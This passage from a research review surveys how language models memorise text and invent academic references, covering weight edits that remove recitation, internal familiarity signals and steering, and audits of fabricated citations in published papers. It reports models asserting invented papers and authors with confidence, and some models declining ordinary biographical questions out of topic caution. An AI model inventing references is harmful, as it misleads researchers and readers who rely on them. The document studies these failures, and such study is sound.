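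If recall and generalisation depended on different weights, researchers could remove one ability and keep the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried this with OLMo 2 7B by separating its weights according to curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

The loss on a memorised passage is very sensitive to changing the weights in certain directions, but these directions differ between passages, so each one matters to few texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest. Its average curvature is 0.01, whereas a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1. Averaging curvature over many texts therefore gives lower values to directions that only a few texts use than to directions that many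 texts share.

The team estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens. They split each weight matrix into components, each linking one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output, and approximated the curvature of each as

curvature of a component ≈ λ × μ

where μ measures how strongly typical text activates the input direction, and λ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the output direction. In three of the model's 32 feed-forward layers, they kept the components with the highest curvature, which together made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest.

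| Task | Accuracy after the edit, as a share of accuracy before |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% |

The closed-book and source-text results fit the earlier finding from the FACTS leaderboard that answering from memory and answering from a supplied text are separate abilities. Accuracy also seems to fall more for rare facts than for common ones. It fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries. The ranking of these types of fact by frequency is rough because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training text. If the pattern extends to references, a model would lose the details of obscure papers first.

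Arithmetic doesn't fit a simple division between recall and generalisation. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before the edit but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Either a model of this size has memorised many sums, or precise calculation needs specialised components that ordinary text seldom uses. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why some tasks depend more on low-curvature components.

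Scoring may explain part of the large gap between recitation and fact recall. A training passage counted as recited only if the model got all 48 tokens right. If the edited model had a 93% chance of getting each token right, it would complete 0.93⁴⁸ ≈ 3% of the passages. The team also tested famous quotations, for which only the last eight tokens had to match. The model completed 16.1% of these, which corresponds to about 80% per token. That is within the range for closed-book questions, so the edit may damage recitation and fact recall by similar amounts per token. These estimates are rough because they treat the tokens as independent.

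The edit made the model somewhat worse in general, raising its average loss on other text from 2.95 to 3.13 per token. Curvature may not be essential to the result, because a simpler edit that used a standard matrix decomposition and no curvature measurements reduced recitation almost as much. The simpler edit left 3.0% of training passages and 17.5% of quotations intact, compared with 3.4% and 16.1% for the curvature method. In a smaller OLMo model, the curvature method did better on quotations.

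An average over many texts also doesn't reveal which items a model has memorised. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a related problem in diffusion models, which generate images. The study found that curvature measured with respect to the input, instead of the weights, could show when a model had begun to memorise, but not how often the model copied a particular training example.

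#### Recitation that relies on general ability

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, concluded that recitation is too closely tied to general language ability to separate cleanly. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on almost the same text, but one copy also saw a few new passages repeatedly.

The team examined about 2,000 tokens from passages that a version with 160 million parameters had memorised. The other version, which had never seen the passages, correctly predicted about a quarter of these tokens, so some of what looks like recitation is ordinary prediction.

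For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied activity from the version that had memorised the passages into the one that hadn't. This could make the second version produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four in a row. They then copied only the input to an attention or feed-forward layer and let the second version's own weights calculate the output. In most layers, this worked in more than half of the cases where copying the output directly had worked, so weights that had never learned the passage could help to recite it. In a few lower layers, the figure was only about 30%, so those layers probably held more of the information specific to the passages.

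Other results support the link between memorisation and general ability. Versions from later in training memorised longer stretches of the new passages than earlier versions. In all but one comparison, the models memorised ordinary passages better than the same tokens in random order. If a model stored a passage as an arbitrary string, the order should matter much less.

Huang and colleagues also found that methods for removing memorised passages often only hid them. With two methods, the model still recited 22% of passages in full when given the original prompts, and 56% when the team tried shifted or reworded ones. When Merullo and colleagues tested their own edit with shifted prompts, the average match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, so their edit had also left some passages recoverable.

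The two studies disagree more about how much damage removing memorised text must do than about the mechanism. To recite a passage, a model needs general ability for the predictable tokens and information specific to the passage for the rest. Removing the specific information is enough to break the recitation, even if most of the weights involved also serve other purposes. An edit like Merullo's might therefore make a model worse at recalling who wrote a paper but leave it able to write well-formed references, though neither team tested references.

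## Whether models register what they do not know

A model with no stored record of a paper can still write a reference to it, and the text gives little sign of this, though the process that produced the text might give more. If the weights hold no authors for a title, the model's probabilities may be spread over many surnames instead of concentrated on one, or its internal activity may differ when it processes an unfamiliar name. Developers could use such a signal to make a model decline to answer, and users could use it to test a reference without looking it up.

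### Asking for the authors again

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) looked for this signal using only questions. They had six models, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, list five titles on each of 200 computer-science topics, then searched the web for each title in quotation marks. By this check, GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its 1,000 titles and ChatGPT 59.6%. The team also asked each model three times, in separate sessions, who had written each work it had listed, and had it rate how much the lists of names overlapped.

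When models were asked repeatedly who wrote a work, their answers tended to agree for real works and vary for invented ones. In one example, a model twice confirmed that a survey of communication complexity existed, but named three authors the first time it was asked who wrote it and two entirely different ones the second time. For GPT-4, the overlap between the authors named separated real from invented titles with an AUC of 0.878, meaning that a random real title had more consistent authors than a random invented one about 88% of the time. Asking GPT-4 ten times whether the work existed did just as well (0.887). With ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better than asking whether the work existed. Neither method worked well with GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models.

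The method needs random sampling, so Agrawal and colleagues used a temperature of 1. At a very low temperature, a model could repeat the same wrong names and appear consistent.

Some invented titles passed anyway because they resembled real ones. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title beginning "Exploratory Data Analysis", two of three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book of that name. Some real titles failed because a model could produce the title but not name its authors.

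Agrawal and colleagues conclude that fabrication is not entirely a problem of training, since a model can detect many of its own inventions when asked the right question. But this evidence comes only from the model's answer to a follow-up question, so it doesn't show that the model had a usable signal while it was writing the invented title.

#### Newer models

These models are more than three years old, and later tests have used different methods. The closest test is Naser's comparison of repeated runs, but he repeated the whole request for references instead of asking about authors.

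In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked newer models directly, without search, whether individual references were genuine. They collected both real and false references, and made most of the false ones by altering real records or having a language model invent them. The table covers five of the twelve models they tested on a set of 1,119 references. The last column shows the share of a model's verdicts that would be correct if half the references were false.

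| Model | False references flagged | Real references flagged | Correct on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 60% |

DeepSeek V3.2 caught as many false references as the Claude models, but mainly because it rejected most references, real or false. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to accept references of both kinds. A test therefore has to separate a model's tendency to reject references from its ability to tell real ones from false ones, because only that ability is evidence that the model registers what it does not know.

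The models did not write these references themselves, so the results don't show how well they would recognise their own inventions. A model could also detect some of the errors, such as a future publication date, without any memory of the literature. The real references came mostly from large machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, which probably made them easier to recognise than typical papers. By default, most of the models flagged too many papers published after their training text ended, because a real paper that a model has never seen looks much like an invented one to it.

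Detecting invented references may not require access to anything the model has stored. Naser trained a standard statistical classifier on the text of his references alone, using features such as the number of authors and the length of the title. Its AUC was 0.876, and averaged 0.834 on models left out of its training. The invented references had slightly fewer authors than the real ones (1.81 on average, against 2.07) and used "et al." less often (5%, against 22%). The lists of papers in some of his prompts may explain part of these differences, because a copied reference keeps the format of the list. Still, a model asked whether a reference is real could be using similar features.

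### Features for known and unknown names

Internal activity allows a test before the model has written anything. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of features:

activity ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

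Each d is the direction of one feature, each a is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. For any one token, most strengths are zero, which makes it easier to see what the active features have in common.

The team asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the names in between. They then scored every feature at the last token of the name:

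separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that worked across all four types of name, the team ranked each feature by its lowest score among the types. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active for LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another was active for the invented names Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

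An invented name might stand out just because it looks odd, so the researchers also tried 283 titles of songs released after the models' training text ended. For these titles, the features for unknown names were active more often and the features for known names less often, which suggests that the features respond to what the model has seen.

Next, the team tested whether the features affect the answer by changing the activity directly, which researchers call steering:

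new vector = old vector + αd

Adding the feature for unknown names made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Adding the feature for known names reduced refusals slightly. The unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, but with this feature added it invented an answer. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals.

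In the upper layers, the attention heads that extract facts normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to the name even when it was known. This would interfere with the extraction step that Geva and colleagues traced, so the feature may help block recall as well as prompt a refusal.

The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, before chat training, yet the features they identified also affected whether the chat version refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training used a distinction the model had already learned. This may explain why Zucchet's model, which had no chat training, gave confident wrong details about unfamiliar people even though it was less confident about them on average.

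The steering was strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the activity it altered, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The labels also make the signal look cleaner than it would be in ordinary use, because the team left out names about which the model got only one fact right. This removed many of the cases in which the model recognises a name but cannot answer a question about it.

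### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used the attribution graphs described earlier to trace a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They compared its responses to the name of a basketball player, Michael Jordan, with its responses to a name it did not recognise, Michael Batkin.

The model continued the plain sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A sentence like this in the training text would nearly always end with a sport, so the model supplied one. When a user asked the chat version which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

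The graph for the apology shows two competing routes. Features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards an apology. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant switch on the "can't answer" group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

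For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate others that stand for a known name or a known answer. These override the default by suppressing the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on the original model. When they activated the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required much stronger activation than occurs naturally. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

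#### A known researcher and the wrong paper

The same features could explain an error in a reference. When a user asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When a user asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, the model said it could not confidently name one.

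In the question about Batson, the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features were active and the known-answer features were not. Activating the known-answer features made the model invent a paper, and the effect grew with the strength of the activation. In the question about Karpathy, several known-answer features were already active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the team heavily suppressed those known-answer features, the "can't answer" features recovered and the model eventually declined to answer.

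The name "Andrej Karpathy" was familiar enough to turn off the refusal, although the model apparently could not recall which papers he had written. Once it had begun an answer, a famous paper from his field was a plausible way to complete it. A model can recognise a name without recalling a particular fact about it, because the two draw on different associations.

GPT-4 made the same kind of error in the other direction when it attributed an invented textbook to Hillier and Lieberman. It confidently supplied authors for a familiar title, rather than a title for a familiar author as happened here. This matters for references because specialists often ask about well-known people in a field, whose names may suppress a refusal even when their less-known papers left little trace in the weights.

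The Karpathy case comes from a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues offer their explanation of it as a hypothesis that their interventions support, and they do not estimate how many invented references arise this way.

### Familiarity and correctness

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the difference between recognising a name and answering correctly. It tested four Polish language models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, by asking each to say in one sentence who or what a name referred to. The names were for athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and each group had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones.

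Besides training probes, he used two simple measures of how concentrated the activity was in a feed-forward layer. One is the inverse participation ratio, which in its usual form is

ratio = (a₁⁴ + a₂⁴ + …) / (a₁² + a₂² + …)²

where each a is the activity of one neuron. It equals 1 if a single neuron is active and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons are equally active. Brzezinka took these readings before the model had produced any of its answer, and they require no examples of right and wrong answers.

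In every model and group, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. Probes reached 0.99 to 1.00. Famous and obscure real names were just as easy to separate (0.96 to 1.00), so the difference did not depend on made-up spellings. For athletes, the number of tokens in a name gave an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.68, which rules out length as the main explanation.

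The models' answers were much less impressive. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge them under two rules. The strict rule required all five to be correct. The lenient rule required the right person and sport and no major invented achievements, but allowed omissions and answers cut off by the length limit.

| Bielik model | Athletes correct, strict rule | Athletes correct, lenient rule |
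|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model distinguished famous names from others almost perfectly but did not give five fully correct answers about any athlete. Small models often identified the person correctly and then added false honours, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski, who never won one. Even with the largest model, a program that accepted every famous name would have let through 23 athletes with at least one answer that failed the strict test.

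It was harder to predict which answers about famous athletes would be right. One probe on the largest model reached an AUC of 0.93, but results varied with the model and the threshold for a correct answer, and one probe did worse than its chance benchmark. Comparing the meanings of the five sampled answers was the most successful method for this task, with AUCs of up to 0.87, but it did worse than the internal measures at spotting invented names (0.71 to 0.83).

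This supports the basic idea behind Agrawal's repeated questions. A reading taken before the answer mainly shows whether the model recognizes the name, while disagreement between answers shows whether it gives the same fact each time. Repeated sampling is closer to what a reader of a reference wants to know, but it misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

The internal signal was present in the Bielik models, but their answers hardly reflected it. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged answer, so 99.88% were direct assertions. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged hedging but did not prevent the models from saying they did not know.

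### What the signals track

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. The opposing view is that truth has its own recognisable pattern. Orgad and colleagues (2025) found information about truth concentrated in the tokens that give the exact answer, according to Brzezinka, but also found that probes trained on one dataset often failed on another. A probe that had found a general signal for truth should be much less affected by a change of dataset.

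Probes for familiarity transfer better. When Brzezinka trained them on one group of names and tested them on another, their average AUCs were 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the model. The large drops all involved cities, for which the question began with "what" instead of "who". When he used the same wording for cities and writers, probes trained on writers identified famous cities almost perfectly (0.999 to 1.000). Some apparent failures of transfer may therefore come from the wording of the prompt. He did not test probes for truth in this way, so the result doesn't show that wording explains their weaker transfer.

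*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up with 12 models, compares the familiarity signal with popularity. It uses 1,200 real Polish names at ten levels of Wikipedia traffic and 240 invented ones. In the largest Bielik model, the probe's score rose with page views (a rank correlation of 0.57). In Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the probes separated real from invented names but barely distinguished popular names from obscure ones (correlations of at most 0.11).

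The difference seems to come from the text the models were trained on. PLLuM's developers built this family of models by training existing ones further on Polish text. This raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in a model with 12 billion parameters and from 0.19 to 0.36 in one with 8 billion. The architecture, tokens and size stayed the same in each pair, so exposure to Polish text is the most likely explanation. The result also suggests that familiarity is a matter of degree in some models and closer to yes or no in others.

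Familiarity still helps somewhat to predict correctness, because both increase with exposure. For the largest Bielik model, the share of answers judged correct rose from 6% for the least viewed tenth of names to 68% for the most viewed tenth. The familiarity score helped to predict errors even after Brzezinka allowed for page views and each name's group. A low score is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, though a high score is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

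Refusals also depend on the type of question. Gemma 4 12B, the only one of the models that regularly declined to answer, did so for 52% to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as partly caution about biographies, not just a judgement of what the model knows. Similarly, when Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of errors in an earlier Gemma chat model, they had to leave out basketball players because the model declined nearly all questions about them. A study that treats refusals as a direct measure of missing knowledge can mistake caution about a topic for a lack of knowledge.

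Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature that predicted wrong answers in that model, with an AUC of 0.73. It was most active in passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a news report on a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This is some evidence of a signal for uncertainty beyond familiarity with a name, but the signal is far weaker than the one that separates known from unknown names.

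The signals may also differ between the fields of a reference. In one model, Chen and colleagues' probes for wrong authors failed to detect wrong titles. Checking each name or title separately would have trouble catching the error in the Karpathy answer, because the author and the paper are both real and well known, and only the link between them is wrong. Obeso and colleagues (2025) used the familiarity signal to flag invented names as a model writes a long answer. This method is better suited to catching an invented author or paper than a real paper with the wrong authors.

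### Turning the signal into refusals

Steering can make a model refuse more often without necessarily making its refusals more appropriate. Brzezinka calculated a familiarity direction in Gemma 4 12B by subtracting its average activity for unfamiliar athletes from its average activity for famous ones. Shifting the activity towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting it the other way lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Random changes of the same size produced no refusals and often made the text incoherent, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the effect.

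Neither change makes the model better at choosing when to decline. That would require more refusals for unfamiliar athletes and fewer for famous ones, but each change shifts every question the same way, reducing one kind of error but increasing the other. The experiment also changed activity throughout the answer, and Brzezinka notes that it doesn't prove that the model's ordinary refusals depend on the same direction.

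A more practical design would use the signal to decide before each answer whether the model should respond, decline or search. Brzezinka simulated this with four models and 320 names. He used the signal to rank the questions by how reliable their answers were likely to be, then calculated the error rate among the accepted answers as he relaxed the threshold. Without a filter, the models were wrong on 60% to 98% of the names. Averaged over all thresholds and models, the error rate was still 80% with the familiarity probe and 71% when he compared five sampled answers. Even good ranking could not lower the error rate much, because these models had so little information about most of the names.

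The comparison favours sampling partly because Gemma's refusals usually counted as correct. When Brzezinka removed the refusals, the model was wrong on 90% of the remaining names and none of the methods helped much. Sampling also requires five answers, while the probe requires only the question, so a system using the probe could search at once instead of first generating an answer it may discard.

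Some commercial models often decline to answer without any such filter, but their refusals also depend on the prompt. In Epoch AI's retest, telling models that wrong answers carried no penalty almost eliminated refusals. That instruction contained no information about the facts, so it must have made the models more likely to guess without changing what they had stored.

The most accurate models still guess more often than they decline. According to Artificial Analysis' figures, when GPT-5.5 failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining about 86% of the time. For Claude Fable 5.1, released months later, the figure was about 73%. The models come from different companies, so the lower figure for the later model doesn't establish a trend. It is also impossible to tell from the scores whether either developer used internal signals of familiarity in training.

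## Model-written references in published papers and search-assisted answers

When a model guesses at a reference and nobody checks it, the guess can end up in print. Two teams searched for such references in 2026 and reported very different totals. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that 146,932 invented references entered four collections of papers in 2025. (This is a different Zhao team from the one that tested models under five sets of instructions.) Maxim Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 in biomedical papers from just over three years, in an audit published as a letter to *The Lancet* and quoted at length in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*.

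### An estimate and a count

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A program looked up each title in two open indexes and found 95.1% of them. The team then used a language model to remove items that were not academic works and to correct titles the program had misread, which left 1.54% without a match. Finally, they searched for these in Google Scholar.

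A reference without a match isn't necessarily invented, because indexes miss real works and software misreads titles. The team therefore used the unmatched share from before ChatGPT as a measure of ordinary error. In simplified form:

invented references ≈ references checked × (share unmatched now − share unmatched before language models)

Suppose the share of references with no match was 1% in 2022 and 1.27% in 2025. Of a million references from 2025, 12,700 would have no match. The formula would give an estimate of 2,700 from language models, but it wouldn't show which ones they were.

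By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The total for the year assumes that these trends continued until December.

The method also assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed as common as before. If authors had started citing more works that the indexes lack, the formula would count those as invented. But there is decent evidence that language models caused much of the increase. The excess was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers followed the same pattern. The estimate leaves out references that pair real titles with invented authors, since the team checked only titles.

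Topaz's team counted individual references instead. They took 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026, and kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number. A program compared each reference with the PubMed record for its number. When the two disagreed and the difference didn't look like a simple mistake, the program searched four indexes for the title. If none had it, the team counted the reference as fabricated.

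Reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the program's precision at 91%, so about 3,700 of the 4,046 flagged entries should be real fabrications. The team did not measure how many the program missed. Invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026, when one paper in 277 contained at least one.

### Why the totals differ

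| | Zhao and colleagues | The *Lancet* audit |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Three preprint servers and a 10% sample of PubMed Central | PubMed Central's open-access articles |
| References checked | 111 million, with or without an identifier | 97.1 million, all with a PubMed number |
| What the total means | Estimated excess of unmatched titles in 2025 | Individual references from 2023 to early 2026 |
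| Total | 146,932 | 4,046 |
| Invented references per 10,000 PubMed Central papers, second half of 2025 | About 1,400 | 51 |

The last row shows that the choice of papers explains little of the difference. Zhao's sample from PubMed Central averages 51 references per paper, and 0.27% of those comes to about 1,400 per 10,000 papers. That is 27 times the rate Topaz's team found in the same archive at about the same time.

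The requirement for a PubMed number probably explains much of the gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no such number, so an invented reference could enter the *Lancet* audit only if a person or software had attached another paper's number to it. Invented references without a PubMed number were among the 23% that the team left out.

The teams also treated garbled titles differently. Topaz's team, for example, counted a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" as an error because it resembles a longer real title. Zhao's program might well have left such a title unmatched. Models often get part of a real title right, so such references could add a good deal to Zhao's estimate.

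Hand checks give some idea of how many unmatched references are false alarms. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, ran a program on 2.2 million references from eight computer-science conferences and had 16 assistants review the 2,530 it flagged. Of these, 1,301 were real papers, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 739 were wrong or untraceable. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five checking tools on 71 genuine references and 33 bad ones. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the bad references but also flagged 36 of the genuine ones.

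Subtracting the earlier rate removes false alarms from Zhao's estimate as long as their share stays constant. The *Lancet* figure is close to a minimum. Zhao's estimate is probably a better guide to the scale of the problem, but it could be wrong in more ways.

### What the printed references suggest about models

The invented references are spread over many papers, with a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models supply a mixture of real and invented references and that authors accept some without checking. This fits the closed-book tests, in which most models produced both.

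Invented references also favour prominent researchers. The names in them were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any known author. But the authors who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in real references from the same month and field. This is consistent with models more easily producing names that were common in their training data.

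Some of this tilt may come from the matching method. The team linked a name to a researcher only if the researcher's other work was close to the subject of the citing paper, and someone with 200 papers has more chances to match than someone with five. The real references in the affected papers also leaned towards prominent authors, perhaps because models had suggested many of those too. However, the people who cited invented works tended to have published less than their peers, and newcomers may cite famous names more often anyway.

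#### What the audits leave open

Neither audit shows how often models invent references, because nobody knows how many correct references the models supplied. A thousand invented references could be 10% of 10,000 suggestions or 2% of 50,000. Authors also remove some invented references before submitting, but later checks remove few. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the invented references remained when journals published the papers.

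The papers don't record which model an author used or whether it could search. Zhao and colleagues found the steepest rise from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that AI search and research agents may have contributed. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that Topaz's team attributes the timing to the 100 to 200 days between a paper's submission and publication. But a 200-day delay after ChatGPT's release would put the rise in mid-2023, and arXiv preprints, which don't wait for a journal, also show it from mid-2024. Slow adoption of chatbots for finding references could explain the timing just as well as AI search could.

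The audits can't establish the cause of any individual reference either. Topaz's team also considers paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale, as a possible cause, and points to two authors who shared 11 papers containing 15 invented references. In a few cases the authors have explained what happened. Dutch scientists who had cited non-existent works said they had asked a chatbot, according to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles*. Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI app he was using to polish a paper had inserted a false reference.

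### False references in the training text

People were citing papers that don't exist long before chatbots. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) traced one such paper, "The art of writing a scientific article", to the publisher Elsevier, which had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. Nearly 400 articles and conference papers cited it. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) attributes these citations to careless writing, poor quality control and possibly a software fault.

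Copying spreads such errors. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for AugMix, a 2020 machine-learning paper, in 16 conference papers. It probably came from OpenReview, the site that hosts the paper, where the "cite" button gave the wrong title. In the researchers' collection, an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one wrong or untraceable reference. In 2025 the rate was 1.61%, more than half of which would be expected even if nothing had changed.

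Databases can make a false reference look real. When Google Scholar finds a reference that matches no document, it may create an entry marked "[CITATION]" from the reference alone. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021. Zhao's team accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so their audit would have counted a widely copied fake title as real.

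Automatic rewriting of text can also corrupt references. *Tortured phrases (2021)* describes an article, online since November 2020, whose reference list includes works on a "counterfeit neural organization". The phrase is a garbled version of "artificial neural network", so at least some of these references may originally have been real.

A model trained on such papers could recall a false reference. This would be both recall, because the reference came from the training data, and fabrication, because the reference isn't real. "Recall of a false reference" seems the best description, since the model does the same thing when it recalls a real paper.

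The distinction matters for detecting the error because a model that had stored the Elsevier example should give the same authors every time, so Agrawal's repeated questions would not expose it. The example's name might also be familiar enough to keep the model from refusing to answer. With an open model, researchers could check by searching the training text for the reference.

Tay doubts that such errors often influence models, because they make up a tiny fraction of the training text, and says he has seen no direct test. He is probably right about most of them. But recall depends on how often a particular reference appears, and a false one with 400 citations appears more often than most real papers. Niimi's curve for GPT-4.1 passed its halfway point at about 90 citations.

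The way models repeat themselves also suggests that recalled false references are a minority. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models the same request several times and calculated

stability = 1 − (distinct titles ÷ all titles)

which is zero if no title ever recurs. For GPT-5, stability was 0.51 for real papers and 0.04 for invented ones. A false reference that a model had stored well should recur about as often as a real one. This could change as more invented references enter the papers on which developers train new models.

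### What changes when a model searches

A model that searches can copy a reference from a page it finds, so it doesn't have to store the details. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Some academic search tools also prevent the model from writing references at all. In a design Tay describes, each retrieved passage carries a code, and the model writes only the code after a statement. A separate program checks that the code belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces it with the reference from the database. The model can still choose the wrong passage, but it can't invent a paper.

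General chatbots usually write the reference themselves, even after a search. *GhostCite* compares 13 models with and without search and reports no consistent benefit from search.

| Share of references that were invalid | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 75.8% | 68.1% |
| Average of all 13 models | 52.7% | 54.8% |

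This is weak evidence that search doesn't help. Xu and colleagues turned on search through another company's service, and they warn that this may not have activated the developers' own search tools. They turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. In the prompt, they also asked for references based on the model's knowledge and required an exact number.

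*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested three models with their developers' own search tools. The models received the title and first author of 931 papers and had to write each reference in BibTeX, a format for reference software. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. The study attributes this gap to the models' reliance on memory, because search should otherwise have closed it.

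However, recent papers are also harder to find. GPT-5 got 59.7% of fields right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026, although both groups appeared after its knowledge cutoff. The study attributes this second drop to search engines that had not yet indexed the newer papers, and the same problem must account for some of the larger gap. The study did not test models without search, so it can't separate the two causes.

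Giving the models an official record to copy helped much more. When a program fetched the record and the models revised their references against it, the share that was fully correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

Rao and colleagues looked for each broken link from search-assisted systems in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. With OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches to write a report, 10.1% of links failed. The archive had copies of about two thirds of those pages, so the agent had presumably found real pages that later disappeared. With four other OpenAI models, the archive had none of the pages behind the broken links, which suggests that the models had made up the addresses. Some of these pages may have existed, though, because the archive is incomplete.

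When the team gave GPT-5.1 a tool for checking links, the share of broken links in its answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool could not classify another 19.7%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

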